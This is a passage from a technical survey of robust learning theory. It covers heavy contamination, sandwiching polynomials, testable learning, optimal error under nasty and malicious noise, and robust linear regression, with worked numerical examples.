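Klivans and colleagues prove the bound using a classifier and its exact opposite, and their proof covers clean data that no classifier in the class fits perfectly. If opt_clean is the lowest error of any classifier in the class on clean data, no learner can guarantee an error below (Q·opt_total + opt_clean)/2. For the class of all functions on a finite set of inputs, they show that no learner can guarantee an error below the full target, Q·opt_total + opt_clean, but the bad outcome in that proof may have a probability of only 2^(−n), where n is the number of inputs. It is still open whether a learner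 can reach the halved target for particular classes and distributions. A randomised classifier might make this possible, as it did when Klivans and colleagues later answered the corresponding question for nasty noise.

### Polynomials above and below the classifier

Under nasty noise, the filter ensures that the corrupted inputs it fails to remove do no more harm on average than wrong labels. This is enough when corrupted examples are a small fraction η of the data. When they outnumber the clean ones, the same average harm per example can add up to more than the total error on all the clean data.

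For example, take a classifier on 1,000 attributes, each +1 or −1, that labels an input positive only if every attribute is +1. On uniformly random inputs, the constant polynomial −1 approximates it almost perfectly, because positive inputs practically never occur. Suppose an adversary adds 1,000 copies of the all-+1 input, correctly labelled positive, to 1,000 clean examples. The classifier still labels every example correctly, but the constant is now off by 2 on half the training set. Regression may then return a polynomial that fits the added examples better and the clean ones worse.

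Sandwiching polynomials rule this out. They are a pair of low-degree polynomials, p_down and p_up, such that

p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every input x,

and the gap p_up − p_down has a small average over the clean distribution. In the example, p_down can be the constant −1. For p_up, we can use the degree-14 polynomial

−1 + 2 · (1 + x₁)/2 · (1 + x₂)/2 · … · (1 + x₁₄)/2,

which equals +1 if the first 14 attributes are all +1 and −1 otherwise. It is never below the classifier. The gap is 2 on one input in 16,384 and zero on the rest, so it averages about 0.00012.

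The gap between p_up and p_down is a low-degree polynomial with a tiny average, so the filter limits its sum over the inputs that remain. Since f lies between the two polynomials, it differs from p_down by at most the gap. After filtering, p_down is therefore close to f on average over all remaining inputs, including corrupted ones. The learner doesn't need to compute p_down or p_up, because the proof only requires that they exist.

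In the example, the gap is 2 at each of the 1,000 added copies of the all-+1 input, for a total of 2,000. For ε = 0.1, the filter allows a total of about 33, so it must remove the copies. Removing them does no harm, even though their labels are correct, because the all-+1 input almost never occurs under the clean distribution.

### A more selective filter

With R = 2, the setting for nasty noise, up to half of the examples the filter removes may be clean. If it removed 2,000 examples, those could include all 1,000 clean ones. For heavy contamination, Klivans and colleagues set R to 2Q/ε, which is 40 for Q = 2 and ε = 0.1. Then at most one in 40 removed examples is clean, apart from a small extra term, so 2,000 removals would include at most about 50 clean examples.

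The mistakes on the m clean examples come from three sources:

- the best classifier's own mistakes, at most Q·opt_total·m;
- the difference between that classifier and p_down on the remaining inputs, which adds at most εm/3;
- clean examples lost to the filter, at most εm/2 through the choice of R and εm/6 through the extra term.

The total is (Q·opt_total + ε)m, and the error on fresh inputs is nearly the same if the sample is large enough.

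A larger R requires the gap between the sandwiching polynomials to average at most order ε²/Q, or about 0.0002 in the example, which is why p_up needed 14 attributes. The theorem also requires a number of clean examples that grows as d^(2ℓ), where ℓ is the degree, which is vastly more than the 1,000 in the example.

### Monotone functions separate the two noise models

Ordinary approximation is not enough in general under heavy contamination. Under nasty noise, it gave a running time exponential in √d for monotone functions on the hypercube, for a fixed ε. Under heavy contamination, however, Klivans and colleagues prove that every learner for these functions needs a number of examples at least exponential in d, even with Q = 2 and ε = 1/4.

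In the proof, the true classifier gives every input the same label, either positive or negative. The adversary draws as many new random inputs as there are clean ones and gives them the opposite label. The learner then sees random inputs, half with each label, and can only guess which half is clean.

A monotone function nevertheless fits the whole set. Monotonicity restricts the labels of two inputs only if one of them is at least as large as the other in every coordinate. For two random inputs, this happens with probability at most 2 × (3/4)^d. If no two inputs in the training set are comparable in this way, any labelling agrees with some monotone function. Then opt_total is zero and the target is ε, or 25%, but any output from the learner has an error of at least 50% under one of the two possible truths. The attack succeeds at least 90% of the time against nearly 200,000 clean examples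 when d = 100, and against about 350 billion when d = 200.

This is consistent with the result for nasty noise, which gives no guarantee when half the data is corrupted. The target under heavy contamination is much stricter here because some function in the class fits both the clean and the corrupted half, even though that function is far from the true one.

### When every added label is correct

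The attack on monotone functions depends on wrong labels. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, study an adversary that may add any inputs after seeing the clean sample but must label them correctly. ("Monotone" here refers to the apparently helpful additions, not to monotone functions.)

The VC dimension V of a class measures its richness as the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. With n clean examples and none added by an adversary, the best learners have an expected error of order V/n. ERM has an error of order (V/n)·log(n/V), and Larsen and colleagues prove that this bound still holds however many correct examples the adversary adds. For V = 10 and n = 10,000, the two formulas give 0.1% and about 0.7%, ignoring constants.

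The learners that are optimal on clean data are less robust. One relies on the test input being interchangeable with the training inputs, and n added examples can raise its error to 1/4 even when V is 1. Others take a majority vote of classifiers trained on large subsets, and a constant number of added examples can raise their error to the same order as ERM's.

Johny (2026), in *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?*, reports that Anay Mehrotra has since shown that no learner can avoid the logarithmic factor for some classes. But Johny also proves that adding correct examples cannot hurt a learner if they only ever shrink the set of inputs it gets wrong. For example, a learner can learn an axis-parallel rectangle by outputting the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples. This rectangle always lies inside the true one, and further correct examples can only enlarge it.

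These results concern the number of examples, not computing time. It remains open whether efficient algorithms can tolerate added examples that are correctly labelled for classes such as monotone functions on the hypercube, where efficient learning depends on knowing the input distribution.

### Lower degrees in 2026

For many classes, the known bounds on the degree of sandwiching polynomials, and therefore on the running time, were very high. The 2026 paper by Klivans and colleagues lowers several of these bounds. The table gives the degree for Gaussian inputs and an average gap of 0.1, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. Functions in the last two classes depend on only k directions of the input.

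| Class | Earlier degree | Degree in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections of k halfspaces | k⁶ | k³ |
| Arbitrary functions of k halfspaces | Exponential in k | k⁵ |
| Convex sets in k dimensions | None known | k⁵ |
| Polynomial threshold functions of degree q in k dimensions | At least doubly exponential in q | q⁶k⁵ |

Earlier constructions built a polynomial for each halfspace and then combined them, so the degree grew with the complexity of the combination. The new construction works with the whole classifier and approximates it with two functions, each replacing the jump at the decision boundary with a steep ramp. One function has its ramp just outside the positive region and lies above the classifier. The other has its ramp just inside and lies below. The two differ only near the boundary, where few inputs lie. A polynomial can follow each function closely within a large ball.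 A second polynomial, tiny near the centre and huge outside the ball, is used to keep each approximation on the correct side of the classifier outside the ball.

For intersections of k halfspaces, the improvement depends on the accuracy required. For an average gap of γ, the new degree is of order k³/γ⁴ and the old one is of order k⁶/γ². Learning under heavy contamination requires γ of order ε²/Q. With Q = 2, ε = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, the new degree is lower only when k is above about 34, and both degrees are far too high to use in practice.

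### Learners that check their own assumptions

All these guarantees assume that the clean inputs come from a known type of distribution. Ronitt Rubinfeld and Arsen Vasilyan introduced testable learning in 2023 to handle cases where this assumption is false. As *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) explains, a testable learner must either output a classifier whose error is at most OPT + ε on the distribution that produced the data, or report that the assumption fails. It may not report a failure when the assumption holds.

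Sandwiching polynomials help here too, because a small average gap on the actual data guarantees a good approximation there, whatever distribution produced them.

Earlier testable learners compared the average of every product of a few coordinates with its expected value under the assumed distribution. Small discrepancies in these averages add up when the polynomials have large coefficients, so the proofs needed a bound on the coefficients. The filter checks the values of the polynomials directly and needs no such bound.

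The original definition also lets a learner refuse because of a tiny deviation. The refusal rule in the previous section avoids this by tolerating a mismatch of up to τ, which adds τ to the error bound. It uses the filter with R = 4τ/ε + 2.

Suppose τ is 0.05, ε is 0.1 and there are 10,000 examples, so R is 4. The learner refuses to answer if the filter removes more than 1,000 examples. If the distributions are close enough, about 500 examples do not fit the assumed distribution, and the proof allows another 250 for chance and for the filter's extra term. The filter may also remove clean examples beyond these 750, but they make up at most a quarter of all the examples removed. The total is therefore at most 750/(1 − 1/4) = 1,000, and the learner answers. The error bound includes τ because the proof counts every removed example as a mistake when the learner answers.

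Under log-concave distributions, the testable learner of Klivans and colleagues handles arbitrary functions of k halfspaces, but its running time is enormous. For two halfspaces and ε = 0.1, with hidden constants set to 1, the degree of its polynomials is exponential in a number above 100 million.

In a related problem, the training data are clean but the test inputs come from a different distribution. The learner has unlabelled test inputs and may decline to label some of them. Earlier efficient methods required sandwiching polynomials with a small average squared gap and bounded coefficients. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that a small average gap is enough, as it is for heavy contamination, and that the coefficients need not be bounded.

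## The lowest error possible, and an efficient learner that reaches it

The polynomial filter reaches error 2η + ε under nasty noise, and no learner can guarantee less than 2η if its classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. If the classifier can answer some inputs at random, the lowest possible error drops to η when the learner knows the input distribution and 3η/2 when it does not. An efficient algorithm that reaches η + ε has existed since September 2026.

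### Where the limit of 2η comes from

The proof by Bshouty and colleagues uses two classifiers, f and g, that disagree on a single input x*, which f labels positive and g labels negative. This input has probability 2η. Let η be 0.05, so that a training set of 1,000 examples contains about 100 copies of x*.

If f is the true classifier, all 100 copies start out positive, and the adversary flips 50 of them to negative. If g is true, all 100 start out negative, and the adversary flips 50 to positive. In both cases the learner sees 50 copies with each label, and all other examples are the same, so the data don't distinguish f from g. A learner that answers "positive" at x* has an error of 10% if g is true, and one that answers "negative" has an error of 10% if f is true.

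ERM comes close to this limit. The true classifier makes at most 50 mistakes on the corrupted training set, so the classifier that ERM chooses also makes at most 50. In the worst case, all of these are on the 950 remaining clean examples. The chosen classifier may also be wrong on the 50 clean examples that the adversary replaced. That makes at most 100 mistakes on the original 1,000 clean examples, or 10%, and with enough data the error on fresh inputs is nearly the same.

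The malicious adversary cannot choose which clean examples disappear, so the limit is lower. Let x* be a point with probability η/(1 − η), about 5.3%. The 950 clean examples then contain 50 copies of x* with the right label, and the adversary adds 50 with the wrong one. The learner sees both labels equally often, and whichever it predicts for x*, its error is 5.3% if the other label is correct.

### Answering at random

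A learner that tosses a fair coin whenever x* comes up is wrong there half the time. Under nasty noise its error is 5% whether f or g is true, which is half the worst-case error of a fixed answer. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, points out that the adversary in the classical proof already produces random labels at x*, while the learner must give one fixed answer. A randomised classifier in effect outputs a probability.

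Randomness matters only for inputs that individually have substantial probability. If each input is rare, as under a Gaussian distribution, the learner can fix its random choice for each input in advance. Good and bad choices average out across inputs, so the resulting deterministic classifier has nearly the same error as the randomised one.

The table gives the lowest error that a learner can guarantee, apart from ε. Blanc proves the values for randomised classifiers.

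| Noise model | Fixed answers | Random answers allowed | Values at η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | 2η | η | 10% and 5% |
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | η/(2(1 − η)) | 5.3% and 2.6% |
| Nasty noise, unknown input distribution | 2η | 3η/2 | 10% and 7.5% |
| Nasty noise, known input distribution | 2η | η | 10% and 5% |

The row for label noise measures error against the true classifier. Agnostic learning usually measures it against the noisy labels, in which case ERM reaches error η without randomness.

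For malicious noise, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had shown in 1999 that randomness could not reduce the error below half the deterministic limit. With a training set of reasonable size, they could reach only 6/7 of that limit, and they asked whether one half was possible.

### Why knowing the input distribution helps

The difference between 3η/2 and η under nasty noise comes from examples that the adversary deletes. Suppose there are 1,003 inputs, the class contains every possible labelling of them, and η is again 0.05. Under the true distribution, an input a has probability 4.9%, an input b 5%, and each of the other 1,001 inputs 0.09%.

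The adversary deletes every example at b. It fills most of the free places with wrongly labelled copies of a, so that a appears equally often with both labels. It fills the rest with wrongly labelled copies of b, which make up 0.09% of the training set.

The learner can only guess the label of a, which adds half of 4.9%, or about 2.5%, to its error. It also cannot find b, which now looks like any of the 1,001 ordinary inputs. Its best policy is to trust the labels of all these inputs, which makes it wrong at b and adds another 5%. The total error is 7.5%, or 3η/2. A learner that knew the distribution would notice that b should make up 5% of the data.

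### One condition for every candidate

To reach the limit for malicious noise, a randomised classifier h must make few mistakes on the clean examples, but the learner does not know which examples are clean. Blanc replaces this goal with a condition that the learner can check. For every classifier c in the class, the expected number of mistakes h makes on the training examples that c labels correctly must be at most half the number of training examples that c labels incorrectly.

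The true classifier is one of the candidates. It fits every clean example, so it can fail to fit only the corrupted ones, about ηn in a training set of n. The condition therefore limits h to about ηn/2 mistakes on the (1 − η)n clean examples, an error rate of about η/(2(1 − η)).

The same h has error at most about 3η/2 under nasty noise, because it again makes at most about ηn/2 mistakes on the surviving clean examples and may be wrong on all ηn clean examples that the adversary deleted.

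As a formula, let h̄(x) be the probability that h answers +1 at x minus the probability that it answers −1. The condition is that the loss

average of c(x)y(2 − h̄(x)y) − h̄(x)y over the training set

is at most zero for every c. An example that c fits adds four times the probability that h gets it wrong, and an example that c does not fit adds −2.

To show that one h can satisfy the condition for all candidates at once, the proof treats the problem as a game in which the learner chooses h and an opponent chooses c. By von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, the learner does as well as if the opponent had to reveal its strategy first, where a strategy is a weighted mix of candidates. The proof therefore only needs to show that for every such mix, some h has an average loss of at most zero.

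This is much easier, because h can depend on the mix and the learner can treat each input separately. Suppose candidates with 75% of the weight label x positive, and h labels it positive with probability p.

- If a training example at x is positive, the candidates that fit it have weight 0.75 and the others 0.25. The condition is 0.75(1 − p) ≤ 0.25/2, so p must be at least 5/6.
- If the example is negative, the condition is 0.25p ≤ 0.75/2, which every p satisfies.

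Any p from 5/6 to 1 works for both labels. When the weight is evenly split, only a fair coin works. Blanc meets these requirements with a randomized rule. With probability 16/19, the rule draws seven candidates from the mix and answers with their majority, and otherwise it answers with a single candidate. With 75% of the weight on "positive", it answers "positive" about 90% of the time. A majority of five would react too weakly when the weight is almost evenly split.

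### Finding the mix with ERM

To find a suitable mix, the learner starts with a single candidate and applies the rule above to get h. It then finds the candidate with the largest loss. If that loss is at most ε, the learner stops. Otherwise it adds the candidate to the mix and repeats the process.

Each search is one call to an ERM program. The candidate with the largest loss is the one that best fits the training set when each example has weight 2 − h̄(x)y. This weight is 3 where h is certainly wrong and 1 where it is certainly right. The procedure turns out to be an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 algorithm for convex optimisation, and it needs only on the order of 1/ε calls. (ChatGPT-5 suggested the connection, which simplified the proof.)

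For a class of VC dimension V, the learner needs on the order of V/ε² examples. If we allow the factor ½ in the malicious bound to rise to 0.51, about V/ε examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

The majority votes are essential. ERM always outputs a member of the class, and choosing a member at random would not be enough here. For example, suppose there are 20 inputs and each member labels exactly one of them positive. The learner sees all 20 inputs equally often, always with a negative label, and η is 1/20.

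Any mix gives some candidate a weight of at most 1/20. This candidate may be the true classifier, and its positive input may have probability zero in the clean data, so that the adversary supplies every example of that input. In that case, a learner that predicts with a random member of the mix has an error of at least 5%, while the optimum is 2.6%. A majority vote of any three different candidates labels every input negative, which is correct on all clean inputs.

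No single learner is optimal for both malicious noise and label noise, so an optimal learner has to know which kind to expect. Suppose only one input ever occurs, two thirds of its labels are positive, and the learner answers "positive" with probability q. These labels could come from a positive true label with malicious noise at rate 1/3, in which case achieving the optimal error of 1/4 requires q ≥ 3/4. They could also come from a negative true label with label noise at rate 2/3, in which case achieving the optimal error of 2/3 requires q ≤ 2/3, and no q meets both requirements.

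### How much corruption each candidate implies

Reaching error η under nasty noise requires a different condition that uses the input distribution. For each candidate c, Blanc computes a lower limit on the share of examples that the adversary must have changed if c is the true classifier. Klivans and colleagues call this number a corruption certificate. The learner looks for an h whose error against every candidate is at most that candidate's certificate. The adversary changed only a fraction η of the examples, so the true classifier's certificate cannot be much more than η. The error of h against the true classifier is therefore at most η + ε.

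The certificate combines evidence from labels that contradict c and from inputs that occur too often. For a region F of the input space, it is the share of training examples that lie in F or contradict c, minus the probability of F under the clean distribution. Suppose F should contain 100 of 1,000 inputs but contains 130, and 20 examples outside F contradict c. If c is true, the adversary must have changed at least 130 + 20 − 100 = 50 examples, so the certificate is 5%. The learner considers many regions and uses the largest value.

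Candidates that disagree can have very different certificates. If the class contains both c and its exact opposite, no h can have a small error against both. But if c fits most of the training set, its opposite contradicts most of it and so has a large certificate.

The proof that a suitable h exists again uses the minimax theorem, so the learner can assume it knows the mix of candidates. The learner takes h to be the weighted majority vote and randomly chooses which inputs each candidate's region includes. Suppose candidates with 80% of the weight label x positive. Each of these candidates' regions includes x with probability 0.375, and the other candidates' regions never include it.

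A positive training example at x contradicts 20% of the weight and lies in the region for another 0.8 × 0.375 = 30%, for a total of 50%. A negative example contradicts 80%. Either way, the example contributes at least one half to the average certificate. The same calculation works for every split of the weight, with a suitable probability in place of 0.375.

The certificate is this half minus the average probability of the regions under the clean distribution. At an input with an 80–20 split, the subtracted amount is 30%, which leaves 20%, the weight of the candidates that disagree with the majority vote there. Averaged over all inputs, the certificate is therefore at least as large as the error of the majority vote against the mix, whatever the adversary has done to the training set.

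The learner needs on the order of V/ε² labelled examples. A reference sample of about V/ε⁴ clean unlabelled inputs can replace an exact description of the distribution. But the learner must search through a huge set of mixtures of majority votes, and Blanc left open whether ERM could make this search efficient.

### Replacing the search with many rounds

Klivans and colleagues solved this problem in September 2026 with online optimisation, a family of methods for making a sequence of choices when the objective changes each round. These methods guarantee that the choices do nearly as well in total as the best single choice in hindsight. The average shortfall per round, called regret, shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

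In each round, the learner uses the majority vote of its current mix of candidates as the classifier and fixes the regions that belong to this mix. It then scores each candidate by the error of the round's classifier against that candidate, minus the candidate's certificate for these regions. By the argument above, the average score over the mix is at most about zero. The learner then shifts the mix towards candidates whose scores have been high so far.

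Over all rounds, the true classifier's average score is at most the mix's average score plus the regret, so it is close to zero or negative. The average error of the rounds' classifiers against the true classifier is therefore at most the true classifier's average certificate plus a small term, which is at most η + ε in total. The learner outputs a randomised classifier that applies the classifier from a randomly chosen round to each input. The learner doesn't need to identify the true classifier, because the regret guarantee covers every candidate.

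If the true classifier kept getting high scores, the mix would move towards it and the majority vote would begin to agree with it, which would lower its scores.

The objective changes between rounds because the majority vote and the regions depend on the current mix. But within a round, the scores are linear in the candidate's labels, so one call to an ERM program finds the candidate to add. The call uses the training set and the reference sample, with weights that the earlier rounds determine. The algorithm is an online version of Frank–Wolfe and takes (300/ε)⁴ rounds. This is polynomial in 1/ε, but ε = 0.1 requires 81 trillion calls to ERM.

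### A weighted filter in every round

ERM is intractable for halfspaces, so Klivans and colleagues also give a version that replaces it with polynomials and a filter. Like the 2η guarantee, this version requires hypercontractive inputs and a reference sample. A polynomial q of degree ℓ replaces the mix.

1. Start with q = 0.
2. Use the sign of q as this round's classifier.
3. Run a weighted filter on the training examples that remain from the previous round.
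4. Compute how the score changes with the coefficients of q, using the remaining examples and the reference sample, and take a small step in the direction that increases it. If the average of q² over the reference sample now exceeds 4, scale q down.
5. Return to step 2. After the last round, output the classifier that picks one of the rounds at random for each input.

The proof compares the sequence of polynomials with a fixed polynomial p that approximates the true classifier. The proof requires the certificate of p to be at most about η, but p may take huge values at corrupted inputs. These values enter the certificate through the sum of v(x, y)·(p(x)² − 1) over the remaining examples. The weight v is 1/4 if the current classifier misclassifies the example and 1/(4(1 + |q(x)|)) otherwise.

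The unweighted filter limits the sum of p² − 1 with equal weights, but the sum can still be large when the weights differ. Suppose p² − 1 equals +1 at one corrupted input and −1 at another. The two values cancel with equal weights, but with weights of 1/4 and 1/8 they leave 1/8. Over many examples, these remainders can add up.

The new filter therefore searches for the polynomial with the largest weighted sum. When that sum is too large, the filter finds a threshold and removes examples as before. Because the weights depend on q, the filter has to run again every round.

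Apart from a small initial loss, the filtering rounds together remove at least as many corrupted examples as clean ones, so repeated filtering does not use up the clean data. With 1,000 examples and η = 0.05, the adversary starts by removing 50 clean examples and adding 50 corrupted ones. In the certificate of p, each missing clean example and each surviving corrupted one counts for at most half an example, so the total is at most 50, or 5%, plus small terms. If the filter removes one clean example along with one corrupted one, the total does not change. In the earlier proof for deterministic classifiers, each missing clean example and each surviving corrupted one counted as a full mistake, which gave 2η.

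### Running times

For Gaussian inputs, or uniform inputs on the hypercube, the algorithm reaches η + ε in the following times, up to logarithmic factors in the exponents:

- d^(1/ε²) for a single halfspace;
- d^(log k/ε²) for intersections of k halfspaces;
- d^(k²/ε²) for arbitrary functions of k halfspaces.

No efficient algorithm had previously reached an error below 2η under nasty noise, even for one halfspace with Gaussian inputs. The exponents are also lower than those of the 2025 filter because the new proof requires only a polynomial p for which |p − f| and |p² − 1| are small on average, where f is the true classifier. Klivans and colleagues construct p by replacing the value of f at each input with its average over slightly perturbed inputs, then dropping the high-degree terms. A low degree is enough if small perturbations rarely change the label. For general log-concave inputs they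 use other approximations, and the exponent for functions of k halfspaces rises to k⁵/ε⁶.

The algorithm is far from practical even when its polynomials have few coefficients. For one halfspace in d = 2 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the required degree ℓ is about 100, and a polynomial of that degree has only 5,151 coefficients. But the number of rounds in the theorem grows as (d + 1)^(2ℓ)/ε⁵, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰ here with constants set to 1.

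Klivans and colleagues wrote an earlier version without AI, which contained the ERM algorithm and a polynomial algorithm that required sandwiching polynomials. They then noticed that a reweighted filter might work inside the loop and asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to complete the proof. The model did so, and the theorem now needs only ordinary approximation. It also proposed a way to turn polynomials with a small average absolute error into ones with a small average squared error. On the hypercube, this conversion uses a bound from OpenAI's September 2026 release of mathematical proofs.

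Because of this conversion, a small average absolute error is enough under nasty noise when inputs are Gaussian or uniform on the hypercube. Earlier work showed that, under these distributions, the polynomial degree needed to reach such an error determines how fast statistical query algorithms can learn under label noise. So for natural classes, if an efficient statistical query algorithm can learn under label noise, then an efficient algorithm can learn under nasty noise, though its running time may have a larger exponent.

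### Is nasty noise harder than malicious noise?

The nasty adversary is at least as powerful as the malicious one, but we cannot tell from the optimal errors whether it also makes learning computationally harder. Blanc and colleagues find that this depends on whether the learner has to work for every input distribution.

If it does, the two models are essentially equivalent. An efficient learner with error e under malicious noise at rate η can be converted into an efficient learner for nasty noise at the same rate, with error about e(1 − η) + η. For e = η/(2(1 − η)), this gives 3η/2, so the optimal errors in the table show that the conversion adds as little error as possible.

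The proof splits the nasty adversary's changes into deletions and additions, and the malicious adversary can also make the additions. Deletions change the distribution of the clean inputs, but the learner works for every distribution, so it has error e on the new one. At worst, it is also wrong on the deleted fraction η. This argument covers an adversary that fixes its corruptions in advance. The theorem by Guy Blanc and Gregory Valiant mentioned earlier extends it to an adversary that sees the whole sample.

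Making the learner more reliable was an unexpectedly difficult step of the proof. Without noise, one can split the data into k + 1 parts, train a classifier on each of the first k, and use the last part to select the best one. Under nasty noise this can fail, because an adversary that sees all the data can coordinate its corruptions across the parts. Blanc and colleagues prove that a more careful procedure can still produce k classifiers whose average error is almost certainly close to the original learner's expected error.

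When the input distribution is known, nasty noise can be far harder to handle than malicious noise. If one-way functions exist, then for any ratio r, however large, there is a class on which, under uniform inputs on the hypercube, an efficient learner reaches high accuracy with malicious noise at some rate η, but no efficient learner reaches even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at rate η/r. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography depends on them.

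Each classifier in this class contains a secret codeword, a string of zeros and ones. On some inputs, the label reveals one bit of the codeword. On the rest, the labels come from a pseudorandom function whose key depends on the codeword, so they look like coin tosses to anyone without the key.

All the codewords have few ones, so the nasty adversary can change every example that reveals a one to show a zero instead. The learner then receives only zeros, whatever the codeword was. The malicious adversary cannot choose which examples to replace. It can add examples that contradict the correct ones, but the learner can detect the tampering when a bit appears with both values. The code lets the learner recover a short list of possible codewords even when many bits are missing. The learner then tests each codeword on the list against the pseudorandom labels.

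This learner gains information from contradictory examples, meaning pairs (x, +1) and (x, −1). Adding such a pair to the training set does not change the output of many ordinary methods. For example, if a method finds a halfspace by averaging the vectors yx, the pair has no effect because it adds x − x = 0 to the sum.

For methods that ignore contradictions, the tolerable rates of malicious and nasty noise differ by at most a factor of two. A malicious adversary can imitate a nasty replacement with two corrupted examples, one that cancels the unwanted clean example by contradicting it and one that serves as the replacement. An efficient method of this kind that tolerates 5% malicious noise can therefore be turned into an efficient learner that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below 2.5%, with almost the same error. Blanc and colleagues also prove, again assuming one-way functions exist,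 that the factor of two cannot be improved in general. They leave open whether using contradictions helps a learner on any natural class.

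## Linear regression with corrupted inputs and responses

In regression, the learner predicts a number, called the response, instead of a positive or negative label. Clean examples follow the linear model

y = β·x + noise,

where β is an unknown list of d coefficients. The noise is independent of the input and has mean zero and standard deviation σ. Under nasty noise, the adversary replaces an η fraction of the pairs (x, y) with pairs of its own. The learner must return an estimate b of β.

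The prediction error of b is the root mean square of b·x − β·x over fresh clean inputs. On a fresh example, the mean squared difference between the response and b·x is σ² plus the square of the prediction error. With σ = 1, a prediction error of 0.5 raises the mean squared difference from 1 to 1.25.

Several guarantees below also depend on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance of the inputs over all directions. Rescaling each coordinate to variance 1 does not make κ small, because inputs with correlated coordinates vary little in some directions. For example, two coordinates with variance 1 and correlation 12/13 give κ = 25. A learner that knows the covariance matrix can transform the inputs so that κ is 1, but this is difficult when it has to estimate the matrix from corrupted data.

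### Why discarding large residuals fails

A residual is the difference between a response and its fitted value. If the adversary can change only responses, it makes sense to limit the influence of large residuals. Least trimmed squares does this by dropping the examples with the largest residuals, and least absolute deviations does it by minimising the sum of absolute residuals instead of the sum of squared residuals. Neither method is safe when the adversary also chooses inputs, because an extreme input pulls the fit towards itself.

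Suppose a dataset has 999 clean examples with a single standard Gaussian input, a true slope of 1 and σ = 1. The adversary adds one example at x = 1,000 and y = 0. Least squares then returns a slope of about 0.001. The corrupted example has a residual of about −1, and nearly half of the clean residuals are larger than that in absolute value. Dropping the ten examples with the largest absolute residuals therefore removes only clean examples.

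Least absolute deviations does no better. At slope 1, the absolute residuals sum to about 1,800, with about 800 from the clean examples and 1,000 from the corrupted one. At slope 0, they sum to about 1,130, all from the clean examples, so the method returns a slope of 0.

The clean inputs must also be restricted, and Bakshi and Prasad (2020), in *Robust Linear Regression*, prove that bounding their variance is not enough, even without noise. Suppose the inputs are zero in one direction except with probability η, when they equal 1/√η or −1/√η. The variance in that direction is 1, but the adversary can replace essentially all the examples with nonzero values there. The learner then has no information about the corresponding coefficient, however small η is. The usual remedy is to assume that fourth moments are at most a constant times the squared variance, which rules out such rare, extreme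 inputs.

### Filtering the inputs first

The example at x = 1,000 is easy to identify from its input alone. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2020), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, therefore run a spectral filter on the inputs, ignoring the responses, until the average squared coordinate is close to 1 in every direction. They then fit the remaining examples with the Huber loss, a classical robust loss that equals r²/2 for a residual r of size at most γ and grows only linearly for larger residuals.

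With the Huber loss, a single example contributes at most γ|x·v| to the gradient in any direction v, however corrupted its response is. Filtering limits the influence of bad inputs by keeping the sum of |x·v| over the surviving corrupted examples small, so their total contribution is also small. The contribution of the clean examples grows with the distance between b and β, so the two can cancel only when b is close to β.

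For Gaussian inputs with a known covariance matrix, the error is of order ση√log(1/η) once there are about d/η² examples. Ignoring constants, this is about 0.02 when η = 0.01 and σ = 1. No algorithm can guarantee an error below order ση. With only a bound on fourth moments, the error is of order ση^(3/4). If the covariance matrix is unknown but every variance lies between 1/2 and 2, the error rises to order σ√η, which is 0.1 for the same η and σ, again ignoring constants.

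The user has to match γ to the noise level. Least absolute deviations also works after filtering and has no such setting, but its guaranteed error is proportional to the average size of the noise and does not shrink with η. Pensia and colleagues can reduce this error with a further round of robust mean estimation.

### Regression as the estimation of a mean

If the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, the average of yx over the clean distribution equals β. A filter for means can therefore solve regression, much as averaging the vectors yx finds a halfspace. *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, 2018) starts from this idea. The vectors yx are more spread out when β is long, so using this filter alone gives an error of order η log(1/η)·√(σ² + |β|²). For η = 0.01, σ = 1 and a β of length 10, this is about 0.46.

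Repeating the procedure removes the error's dependence on β. Subtracting b·x from every response leaves a regression problem whose coefficient vector is β − b, which has length 0.46 instead of 10. A second pass reduces the error to about 0.051 and a third to 0.046, which is η log(1/η).

Because each pass reuses the same data, b depends on the sample. If b points along one of the clean inputs, that example has a residual of order √d, and the product of its residual and input has length of order d. A few such products can make clean data look corrupted unless there are about d² examples. The algorithm therefore sets aside examples with large residuals while it filters, then puts them back afterwards because most of them may be clean.

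If the covariance matrix is known, the algorithm achieves an error of order ση log(1/η) with about d/η² examples. If it is unknown, the algorithm first estimates it robustly, which takes about d²/η² additional inputs without responses. For d = 10,000 and η = 0.01, d/η² is 100 million and d²/η² is a trillion. An exponential-time search needs only about d/η² examples, whether or not the covariance is known.

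### Sum-of-squares methods

Adam Klivans, Pravesh Kothari and Raghu Meka introduced another approach in 2018, which does not need Gaussian inputs. Bakshi and Prasad later improved its error to the best possible order. The learner searches for a complete artificial dataset that agrees with the observed one on all but ηn examples, together with coefficients b, subject to three conditions:

- the k-th moments of the inputs and residuals are bounded relative to their variances, for some even k of at least 4;
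- b is exactly the least-squares fit to the artificial data;
- large residuals do not tend to coincide with large inputs.

The last condition is a testable substitute for the independence of noise and inputs. The original clean sample meets all three conditions (with its own least-squares fit), so a solution exists. Any other solution agrees with the clean sample on all but a 2η fraction of examples. Only those examples can make the two least-squares fits differ, and the moment bounds limit their effect to order ση^(1−1/k).

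For k = 4 this is ση^(3/4), or about 0.03 in the running example. If the noise can depend on the inputs, the last condition no longer holds, and the best possible error is of order ση^(1−2/k). The 2018 method required only that the artificial data agree with the observed data. Bakshi and Prasad put its error at order η^(1/2−1/k), or about 0.32 for k = 4.

Searching over all artificial datasets takes exponential time. The sum-of-squares method replaces the unknown dataset with a list of numbers that play the role of averages, one for each low-degree product of the unknowns. It requires the "average" of every squared low-degree polynomial to be non-negative. This turns the search into a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem solvable in polynomial time. The numbers need not be the averages of any real collection of datasets, but they satisfy every inequality that has a low-degree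 proof using only the given conditions and the fact that squares are non-negative. Bakshi and Prasad found such a proof that b must be close to β, so the learner can return the "average" of b.
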